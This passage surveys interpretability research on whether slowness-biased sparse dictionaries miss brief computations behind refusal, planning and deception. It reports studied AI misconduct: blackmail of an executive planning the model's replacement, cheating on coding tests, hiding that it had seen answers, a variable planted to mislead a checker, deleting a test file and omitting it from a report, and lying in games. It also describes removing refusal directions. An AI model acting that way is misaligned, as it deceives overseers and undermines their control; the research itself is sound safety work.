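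In text, the topic or language of a document could act like the fixed background. These experiments used JEPAs, not SFA, but Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) describe a close mathematical connection between the two in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*.

### What later work changed

Researchers have since found several partial remedies, but *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) still calls the problem an "unsolved flaw". In its simulated robot task, adding fixed noise to each episode made a network trained on images lose the positions of both the robot's gripper and the block it had to move.

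*H-JEPA* (2026) proves that variance requirements cannot solve the problem. They constrain the overall distribution of encodings but not their order. Backgrounds that vary enough between episodes can produce any required distribution while staying constant within each episode. The experiments used robot videos whose scenes changed with every episode. In all 15 runs with only this kind of guard, the predictor made almost no use of the robot's actions. Adding inverse dynamics prevented this, but it requires a record of the actions.

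The same work tested a reversed slowness term, which rewards change between frames. The predictor no longer just repeated its input, but none of these runs clearly beat a baseline that assumed no action. If the reward is large enough, any change becomes worth encoding, even random movement. A dictionary that favoured fast features would probably similarly fill up with noise before it represented rare decisions.

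Gulati and Nemenman (*Contrast encodes inductive bias*, 2026) traced the contrastive version of the failure to the choice of examples. A contrastive loss trains the network to match its prediction to the correct frame and not to wrong ones. If all the wrong frames come from other videos, the network can rule them out by the background alone. Gulati and Nemenman instead took them from other moments in the same video, which share the same background. The probe's error under fixed noise then stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the dot's position. They found the same pattern in recordings of a real pendulum. Some errors remained when the noise lasted about as long as the video, but longer videos reduced them.

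A contrastive dictionary for text involves the same choice. Comparing a token with tokens from other documents would reward features for the topic, while comparing it with distant tokens in the same document would reward features that change within the document. Neither comparison would do much to reward a feature for a one-token event, because the loss would still pull neighbouring tokens together and the event is present at only one of them.

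Karmann and colleagues found that a shortage of space in the encoding was not the cause. Their Pong encodings had 192 numbers, although six were enough to describe the positions and the score. With a standard guard against collapse, the probe error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score and 1.00 for both the ball and the bats. Tuning the guard reduced the ball's error to 0.16 but did not fix the problem for most moving objects in two more complicated games.

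They addressed this by requiring each pair of successive encodings to predict an encoding of the difference between the two frames. This reduced all three Pong errors to 0.005 or less and raised the average success rate across four control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background from 20.4% to 81.8%.

The failure was also hard to notice. In one of the other games, the error for a jumping dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1, then climbed back to 1.0 as training continued. This rise was not visible in the training loss. Overall measures of a dictionary, such as its FVE, could likewise look good even if the dictionary failed to capture a brief event.

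### Unpredictable events that matter

The dot in these videos moves constantly, but only a little between frames. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a signal closer to a brief event. A patch in the corner of each image showed one of two values, chosen at random for every frame, and this value determined which action earned a reward. This signal has a delta value of 2, the same as an isolated one-token event.

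Four kinds of JEPA trained without rewards almost completely discarded the patch. On the main task, probes recovered its value 51–52% of the time (chance is 50%). The rest of the encoding was still rich, so it had not collapsed. Making the basic version's encoding 64 times larger raised accuracy only to 56%. Reconstruction gave 100%, because it preserved everything in the image. Adding a reward-based training term also gave 100%, and still gave 77% when only 2% of the steps had reward labels.

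However, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that a JEPA selects features as a set, so a feature that is hard to predict can still be worth encoding if it helps to predict others. In their example, a traffic light's next colour may be random, but its current colour determines whether a cyclist will stop. They tested this with a simulated light that influenced which of two images would be replaced next. The stronger its influence, the better a probe could recover the light from the encoding.

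A sudden decision to deceive could be like the traffic light. In the backup example, whatever happens at "fourth" may be hard to foresee, but it helps predict the words that follow, so a dictionary that learned by prediction might keep it. A plain slowness penalty doesn't favor predictive features, since it compares each feature only with its own earlier value.

### Easy features in contrastive learning

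Fixed backgrounds are one case of a broader problem called feature suppression, in which a model learns some useful features but not others. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied this problem in still images by training networks to match two altered versions of the same picture. In one test, both versions also carried the same random number in extra image channels. The number alone can identify the matching pair, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn what the picture shows.

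*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) varied how informative the number was in this test. Suppression grew worse as the number became more informative and eased as the encoding became larger. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains why reducing the contrastive loss is not generally enough to prevent suppression. It also found that changing the examples a network compares can change which features the network learns. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, so that later stages add features that earlier ones missed.

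A larger dictionary may reduce suppression if neighbouring tokens share several lasting properties, such as topic and tone, but it is less likely to help with a one-token event, because neighbouring tokens do not share it.

### What reconstruction can protect

Reconstruction preserved both Sobal's moving dot and Pendharkar's random patch, which is good evidence that it can keep fast-changing content that a slowness objective would discard. But the dot and the patch were present in every frame, and neither network was limited to a few active features at a time, so the experiments don't show that a sparse dictionary would preserve rare content.

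Sobal and colleagues warn that reconstruction can lose important objects, because its loss doesn't distinguish them from unimportant ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in video prediction, where averaging the error over a whole frame lets the many static regions outweigh the few that move. Averaging an SAE's loss over tokens puts rare events at the same disadvantage.

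By a rough calculation, the incentive to learn a feature for a brief event could be very small. If the event occurs on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 5% of the variation in the hidden state at that token, a perfect feature for it would raise the dictionary's FVE by about 0.0000005. In the standard SAE of Bhalla and colleagues, about 16,000 features together reach an FVE of 0.76, an average of roughly 0.00005 each, which is about a hundred times as much.

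Adding a slowness term would further reduce the incentive to represent an abrupt event, but the effect depends on which features the term covers. A term that covers the whole dictionary could make it miss a borderline event it would otherwise represent. If some features are exempt, the dictionary is more likely to use them to represent the event, provided the event is common or strong enough to be worth reconstructing.

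Either design would be less likely to miss a lasting state with an abrupt onset, partly because such a state has a low delta value. If the state stayed on for 100 tokens after each onset, its feature could also reduce total reconstruction error by up to 100 times as much as a feature for a single-token event of the same strength.

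## Refusal: how many tokens the decision occupies

A slowness prior could hide the computation behind a refusal mainly if that computation is short, and the length of the answer doesn't show whether it is. In an example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, took 325 tokens to decline a request for help with burglary. The decision could have lasted for all 325 tokens or only one, or it could have been over before the answer began.

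A chat model reads the user's instruction inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark whose turn it is. A few template tokens follow the instruction, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. At the last of these tokens, the model chooses the first word of its answer. If the model answers without reasoning first, that word often determines whether it refuses.

### Early findings, from 2024

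Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer $l$ and template token $i$, they subtracted the mean hidden state on the harmless instructions, $\nu$, from the mean on the harmful ones, $\mu$:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

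For each model, the researchers kept the difference that best controlled refusal, now known as the refusal direction. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added more of it, the models refused harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues found the best refusal direction at the last template token in nine models, the second-to-last in one, and the fifth-to-last in three. In those three models' templates, the fifth-to-last token is the marker that closes the user's turn, directly after the instruction. These positions don't show how long the refusal signal lasts, because Arditi and colleagues searched only the template tokens and added or removed the direction at every token at once.

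They also examined attention heads, the separate units within a model's attention layers. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token attended mainly to the instruction. This reflects how these models generally work. Each token's hidden state starts from the token itself, so a signal lasts only if the model writes it again at every token. But later heads can look up something the model wrote only once, so a computation of one or two tokens can affect a whole answer.

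Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with those of the base models. On harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, the predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. The safety-trained models also opened their refusals in nearly fixed ways. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

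Once a refusal has begun, the rest of it may need no further decision. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had not learned to refuse, but they continued the sentence to fit its opening, much as the model in the backup example might write "without errors" after "finished".

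This evidence concerns outputs, so a safety-trained model could still keep a refusal signal active throughout its answer. How far into the answer the effect extends also depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer, up to token 128. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with a staged training method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method.

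### Recognising harm

Arditi and colleagues warned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 by using harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the hidden states for these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for accepted harmless ones.

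The hidden states at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model was about to accept still grouped with other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last template token, the hidden states grouped by whether the model would accept the request, and the same harmful request now grouped with other accepted requests.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the difference causally. They asked the models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. The right answer was "No". Adding the harm direction changed the models' answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

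Recognition of harm is the best candidate for a lasting state already present in the prompt. It begins before the answer and remains relevant while the conversation stays on the subject. But the signal seems patchier than a lasting state would be. A summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers neighbouring positions, including every template token, and reports that only the last token of the instruction fitted the harm pattern in all three models. Other tokens may still carry information about harm, since a token that does would fail this test if refusal dominated there.

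Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, followed the refusal signal through the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They wrote 40 pairs of instructions that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied hidden states from the harmful version into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused. Apart from the harmful word itself, copying had the strongest effect at the tokens just after it, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last token.

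This resembles a brief event with an echo at the end of the prompt. However, the experiment tests whether the state at one position is enough to cause a refusal, and a signal spread thinly over many tokens might fail that test at each of them. The experiment also can't distinguish a representation of harm from a decision to refuse, because a copied state that represented only harm could trigger that decision later, at the template tokens.

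The signal also seems intermittent once the model starts writing. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) sampled hidden states every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. At each point they also inserted the template tokens that open an assistant's turn. Probes on the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, while probes on the latest token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

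Information about harm was therefore available throughout, but it was clearest at template tokens, which occur once per turn in a normal conversation. An SAE feature for the judgement of harm could be strongly active for only a token or two, even when the text remains harmful for hundreds of tokens.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found harm and refusal directions in ordinary answer tokens, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of each answer. In a late layer of the Llama model, each direction remained aligned with its counterpart from the prompt, so a single feature could in principle cover both prompt and answer. A harm signal also appeared in answers to some disguised requests that had not registered as harmful in the prompt.

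These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because averaging pools weak evidence from many tokens. Averaging also hides how long the signal lasts, since a strong signal on a few tokens can give the same average as a weak one on all 32. If the harm signal is present throughout an answer but fluctuates from token to token, SFA would not treat it as slow.

One experiment suggests that a model refuses only when the harm signal is repeated across tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added the harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. In a single forward pass, this made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared within about two layers. Adding the direction at every generated token restored refusals, with a recovery score of 0.65. The comparison is inexact because the single-pass test measured the probability of refusal words,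 while the repeated test measured whole answers. Still, adding the direction once was not enough in this model, which supports the view that refusal depends on a lasting signal.

### Choosing to refuse

In ordinary chat models, the decision to refuse looks more like a brief event, or at least starts like one. Zhao and colleagues found that the grouping changed from harm to refusal within the template, which in many models is only about five tokens. A feature active on exactly those five tokens would have a delta value of about 0.4, compared with about 2 if it were active only on the last one.

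The wording of a refusal takes shape even more locally. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The refusals opened with phrases like "I'm sorry, but I cannot", in which "sorry" is the third token and "cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't", is the seventh. At layer 18 of 28, neither token was the top prediction in any refusal. By layer 23, "sorry" was the top prediction in all 17.

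Each of these words therefore became the top prediction late in the computation for a single token. But *Refusal-Gated Decoding* cautions that this does not show where the model computed the decision to refuse. That may have happened earlier, at the template tokens, and the late layers may only have converted the decision into words.

Sparse autoencoder features also suggest a short computation at the start. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down a small model's refusal direction using a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time. Several features contributed to the direction, mostly ones related to refusal style. Only one promoted the opening word "As", as in "As an AI", and this word accounted for the causal effect.

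A feature that only promotes an opening word needs to be active only at the token before that word. The features for style could stay active much longer. A dictionary with a slowness prior might therefore represent the style of a refusal well but miss the feature that started it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used an ordinary SAE, so it doesn't test this.

It is also unclear how much of a decision such a feature represents. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the paper's authors replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words that express refusal. If so, a dictionary that missed the opening feature would miss the trigger for a phrase, and the more important judgement might be the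 earlier recognition of harm.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found a similar division across 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to refusals of requests that the model was unable to carry out. Each kind had its own direction, which the paper attributed to a shared core of SAE refusal features combined with category-specific features that shaped the style. A tool that represented only the style features could still show which kind of refusal was under way.

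Analysts can also filter out brief features when they choose which ones to study. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for refusal features in a model's response to one unsafe request. It considered only features that were active on at least two tokens of the response, which left fewer than 100 candidates and kept the search manageable. This rule would exclude a feature that marked the decision at a single token, even though the dictionary had no slowness prior.

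Refusal is easier to locate than other brief events because the template tokens occur at a fixed place in every turn. With a per-token encoder, an analyst can read all the active features at the last template token, however briefly they are active. Template tokens are also common in chat data, so a dictionary trained on that data should be more likely to represent what happens there than an event at an unpredictable position. This would not apply to a dictionary trained only on web pages, which rarely contain chat templates.

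It is uncertain whether the refusal signal persists after the first word. The averages reported by Chua and colleagues suggest that some of it continues into the answer, which would make refusal a lasting state with an abrupt onset. Qi and colleagues' results with base models show that a refusal can continue without such a state. An experimenter could settle the question by measuring the refusal direction at every token of many refusals and counting how many tokens each active run lasts, but none of the studies above reports this count.

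A comparable measurement exists for diffusion language models, which refine all the words of an answer over many steps instead of writing them in order. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) counted the consecutive steps during which refusal words remained likely in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. Refusal signals often appeared even when the final answer was unsafe, but they were too weak or too brief to determine the text. These durations are counted in refinement steps, not tokens, so they don't carry over to ordinary models. But the results show that a model can begin to refuse without leaving any trace in its answer, and a safety analyst would probably want to know when this happens.

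### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision to refuse can extend over many more tokens. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain of thought made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answers that followed the same chain almost always had the same outcome, with an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

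To find where in its reasoning a model settled on complying or refusing, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, the outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

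The early decision in the DeepSeek model could be brief, because a few words at the start of the sentence may determine everything that follows. But cutting the text by sentence can't show which token mattered. It also can't show whether any internal state persists, since the opening sentence stays in the context and later tokens can depend on it directly. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit a single sudden decision, although it could be an average over several small ones.

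In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the hidden state at the final token of a text. They applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score. In reasoning models with poor safety performance, the score on harmful requests rose gradually and plateaued at about the same height as in well-behaved models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, in the fixed sequence that closes the chain of thought, and the models complied.

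Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop at the same tokens, and in some cases the score rose. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Switching off a few percent of these heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. This is good evidence that what happens at the closing tokens affects behaviour.

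It is less clear whether the long plateau represents refusal. Yin and colleagues took their refusals from harmful prompts and their normal answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harm instead. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at template tokens reflect the decision to refuse more than the harmfulness of the prompt. Part of the drop could therefore come from a change in what the hidden state represents at those tokens rather than the loss of an intention to refuse. Safer models show no drop even though their reasoning also ends with template tokens, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

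The plateau appears to be a lasting state that ends abruptly. SFA penalises a sudden end no more than a sudden onset, so a slow feature could represent the plateau and, with a per-token encoder, the drop too. But if the score recovered as soon as the answer began, the drop would be a brief event. Yin and colleagues stopped measuring at the end of the reasoning, so their results don't show whether it recovered.

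A temporal filter would be more dangerous here than for a refusal that is just beginning. Suppose a refusal feature has activation 1 throughout the plateau and 0 at the last three tokens of the reasoning. A ten-token running average would still be 0.7 at the last token, so the analyst would see a strong refusal signal just as the model started to comply.

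## Deception and planning: brief computation or lasting state

A refusal usually forms at the template tokens, but a lie can start at any word. A dictionary trained with a slowness prior could still reveal the lie if the model stayed in a deceptive state for as long as it kept lying.

The model might not need a lasting state to maintain a lie. Its attention heads could instead retrieve information from earlier tokens whenever the next word depends on the lie, and between those retrievals the hidden state may contain nothing about deception. The activity would then come in short bursts, and a slow feature would have little to represent.

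Direct evidence about spontaneous deception is scarce. Most of the relevant experiments concern rhyming poems, emotions, and lies that researchers asked for or staged.

### A plan stored at a line break

A model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line on a suitable word, and choosing that word in advance helps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

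The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features. This is a relative of the SAE whose features reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to find its rhyme only at the end of the line.

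The features were active at that token only. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed them and added a feature for "green" at one token position after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The plan also shaped the words in between, since suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line that fit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

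A feature active only at such newlines would have a delta value of about 2, even though the plan matters for the next seven words.

The "green" feature activates both during planning and on the word "green" in ordinary text, including misspellings. A dictionary can therefore learn it from common examples, which makes a one-token plan less likely to be missed than its rarity alone would suggest. But a feature for a single word is brief in ordinary text too, so a dictionary that applies a slowness term to only some of its features would probably represent the plan among the features without that term.

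Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the features needed to detect the plan. The plan could also be present at other tokens, along directions that the transcoder did not learn.

Later studies disagree about how common this kind of planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line boundary in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui swapped hidden states between runs to see which ones the output depended on, only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering at the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in many models, and calls implicit planning universal.

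These results may be compatible. Steering shows that a model can follow a plan that someone inserts, while swapping hidden states tests whether the model uses plans it forms itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, requiring the same representation to cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. By that standard, even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, although they often identify a rhyme early. Detecting a plan with a probe at one token therefore doesn't show that the plan affects anything.

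### Lies told on instruction

A similar pattern appears when researchers tell a model to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They applied the logit lens to the template tokens between the question and the answer. In the middle and later layers, the predictions at these tokens already included false answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

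They then switched off parts of the model, averaging the results over 200 examples. Disabling the MLP layers at the template tokens, in roughly the first half of the network, often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention showed that the template tokens attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer read the result around layer 13. When the researchers told the model to be truthful, it didn't use the template tokens in this way.

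For a one-word answer, most of the computation behind a lie happens over a handful of tokens, but the pattern looks different in longer answers. Huan and colleagues derived a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts and used it to score each token of a false answer about artificial intelligence. The scores were higher than in an honest answer, especially at the words that made up the lie. This resembles a lasting state with peaks, but it is only one example.

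The experimental design could produce the lasting part of the signal. An instruction to lie stays in the context, so the model can attend to it at every later token, and a direction derived from such prompts may represent the instruction instead of any decision by the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) plots probe scores token by token for a deceptive persona and an honest twin that differ only in the persona the system prompt assigns. This is a good test of whether context reaches each token because it rules out differences in wording. But the assigned persona also stays in the context and could cause a lasting signal. In the backup example, nobody tells the assistant to lie, so a lasting signal would have to come from the model's own earlier computation.

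High accuracy on whole responses doesn't show whether deception is a brief computation or a lasting state. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn built linear probes for staged settings such as insider trading and role play. According to a summary by Huan and colleagues, the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Huan and colleagues also warn that the probes may have learned to detect text about deception rather than deception itself. In either case, each response gets a single score, which could reflect a signal in a few tokens or in hundreds.

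How a probe combines its token scores determines whether it can detect a brief computation or a lasting state. *AgentDecept* (2026) studies tool-using AI agents under pressure to misreport their results. Its probes score each of the assistant's tokens and keep the maximum, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag an entire task. Averaging the scores would instead favour deception that lasts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also tests a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

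### The search for a persistent emotional state

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a lasting state, although they studied emotions, not deception. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over each story, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the mean across emotions.

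On new text, the vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase, not the character's underlying mood. In one test, the text introduced two people with different emotions and mentioned them again later. At each later mention, the vector for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers. This is consistent with the model looking up an emotion when it is relevant.

The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the answer. On eight test prompts, the vectors' values at this colon had a correlation of 0.87 with their average over the first 20 tokens of the answer, compared with 0.59 for their values at the punctuation ending the user's message. Like the newline in the couplets, the colon seems to hold information about what comes next.

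Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to find a representation that stayed active on every token. They collected dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, and was 76% for hidden emotions. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

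But the classifier's output was weak on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. They conclude that if a persistent state exists, the model either represents it nonlinearly or stores it in the vectors that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens. In the second case, no feature of the current hidden state would need to be active between lookups, so removing the slowness prior from a dictionary would not reveal such a feature.

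Their results still show some persistence. One pair of prompts described a marriage as going either "really hard" or "really good", then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the difference in the "happy" vector persisted at a low level through the shared words and became much larger at the colon. Some of the fluctuation between tokens also came from sources other than emotion, since the scores fluctuated less when the researchers removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. A probe score that fluctuates between tokens is therefore weak evidence that the computation behind it is brief.

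The emotion vectors also show that averaging during training doesn't necessarily smooth out later readings. The researchers built each vector from averages over whole stories, but its readings could still rise and fall sharply when they applied it to one hidden state at a time. However, the emotions were present through much of each story, so this doesn't show that averaging would preserve an event that lasts only one token.

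Two staged tests connect these vectors to misconduct. In the first, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who is about to restrict or replace it is having an affair. In one transcript, activation of the "desperate" vector peaked when the assistant read the executive's panicked email and again when it decided on blackmail, then dropped during a later exchange with the chief executive. In one version of this test, the assistant blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%.

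The other test gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. The vector rose more gradually, over several failed attempts, and was high when the model settled on a trick that would pass the tasks' tests. Adding the vector could make such cheating more common without any visible sign of emotion in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues added it throughout each test, so their results don't show whether adding it for only one or two tokens would have been enough. The vector also represents desperation, which is a motive for deception, rather than the deception itself.

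### Concealment that nobody asked for

Some of the best examples of unprompted concealment come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic plotted SAE features over the text of several episodes. It also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a hidden state into a short text description.

In one episode, the model came across the correct answers to a task and tried not to raise suspicion. While it reasoned that its access had been unintentional, features related to rationalising theft were active. When it chose a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight", the active features concerned avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation. Different features were active at different steps of the concealment, so the episode doesn't suggest that a single deception feature stayed on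 throughout.

In a second episode, from training, the model used macros despite instructions prohibiting them and defined an unused variable, No_macro_used=True. On that line's tokens, the verbalizer produced descriptions of a marker meant to mislead a checker. The line is only a few tokens long, and the surrounding text contained no such reasoning.

The third episode shows how duration can influence an analyst's judgement. The model was told to fix failing tests without modifying the test files. It broke another test, deleted that test's file, and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer described reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature represented this reasoning. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions covered so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic did not test whether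 the reasoning affected what the model did.

That inference is sensible when a tool is noisy, but it amounts to a slowness prior that the analyst applies by hand. If the same description had appeared at only one token, Anthropic would have had less reason to believe it. The 10% figure also doesn't show how slowly the signal changed. A feature active on 10% of tokens would have a delta value of about 2.2 if those tokens were isolated, and about 0.1 if they came in runs of 20.

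Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic read the verbalizer's descriptions at one position per turn, the colon after "Assistant", to find out whether the model represented a test scenario as a test. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, it found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of turns, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. In most of the test turns with these signs, the model wrote nothing about being tested. An unstated judgement can therefore be readable at one token, but these counts don't show whether it persists beyond that token.

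Real cases of long, planned deception would be the best place to look for a lasting state, but they are hard to find. For a later model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of internal use found no long-horizon strategic deception. The model did comply more often than its recent predecessors with system prompts that asked it to assert falsehoods it judged low-harm. The card also rates it among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, so the absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

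### Deception features that stayed silent

A standard SAE can fail to reveal a lie even without a slowness prior. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models at the critical moment of a social deduction game. Each model read an invented history of the game in which it secretly led one side. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance. A model that told the truth would probably lose, and nothing enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each.

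The researchers checked features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features they expected to activate, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. Using SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down. None of these changes stopped the lying, although adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

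A brief computation could explain these results, but so could other things. Automated labelling may have given the features the wrong names. The model may represent a bluff in a game differently from a betrayal in a news story. It may also spread deception over many features. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched for separate directions that encode deception, removing each one they found before searching again. They counted about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these may reflect properties that only accompany deception in the data, but with so many directions, one labelled feature is unlikely to cover every lie.

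DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and compared average feature activations between responses that carried out a trade and responses that refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation and the execution of trades, so they probably show whether a response contains a trade rather than whether the model is deceiving anyone.

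If a slow dictionary also showed nothing during the game, the slowness prior would therefore not necessarily be at fault.

### Answers that turn on one token

If lies depend on single tokens, it helps to know how often answers in general do. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through one answer to each question token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance, they substituted it and had the model finish the answer 30 times. From these completions, they estimated how likely each final answer was at every point in the text.

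In one example, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, it almost always answered Mia Sara. Other forks occurred in less obvious places, such as at an opening bracket.

Bigelow and colleagues summarised each task with two numbers. The first is the share of answers with at least one change point, a token where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly. The second is the survival rate, the chance that the model finishes an answer without picking an alternative token that greatly changes the outcome. A great change is roughly a move from even odds to 92% against 8%.

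| Task | Answers with a change point | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
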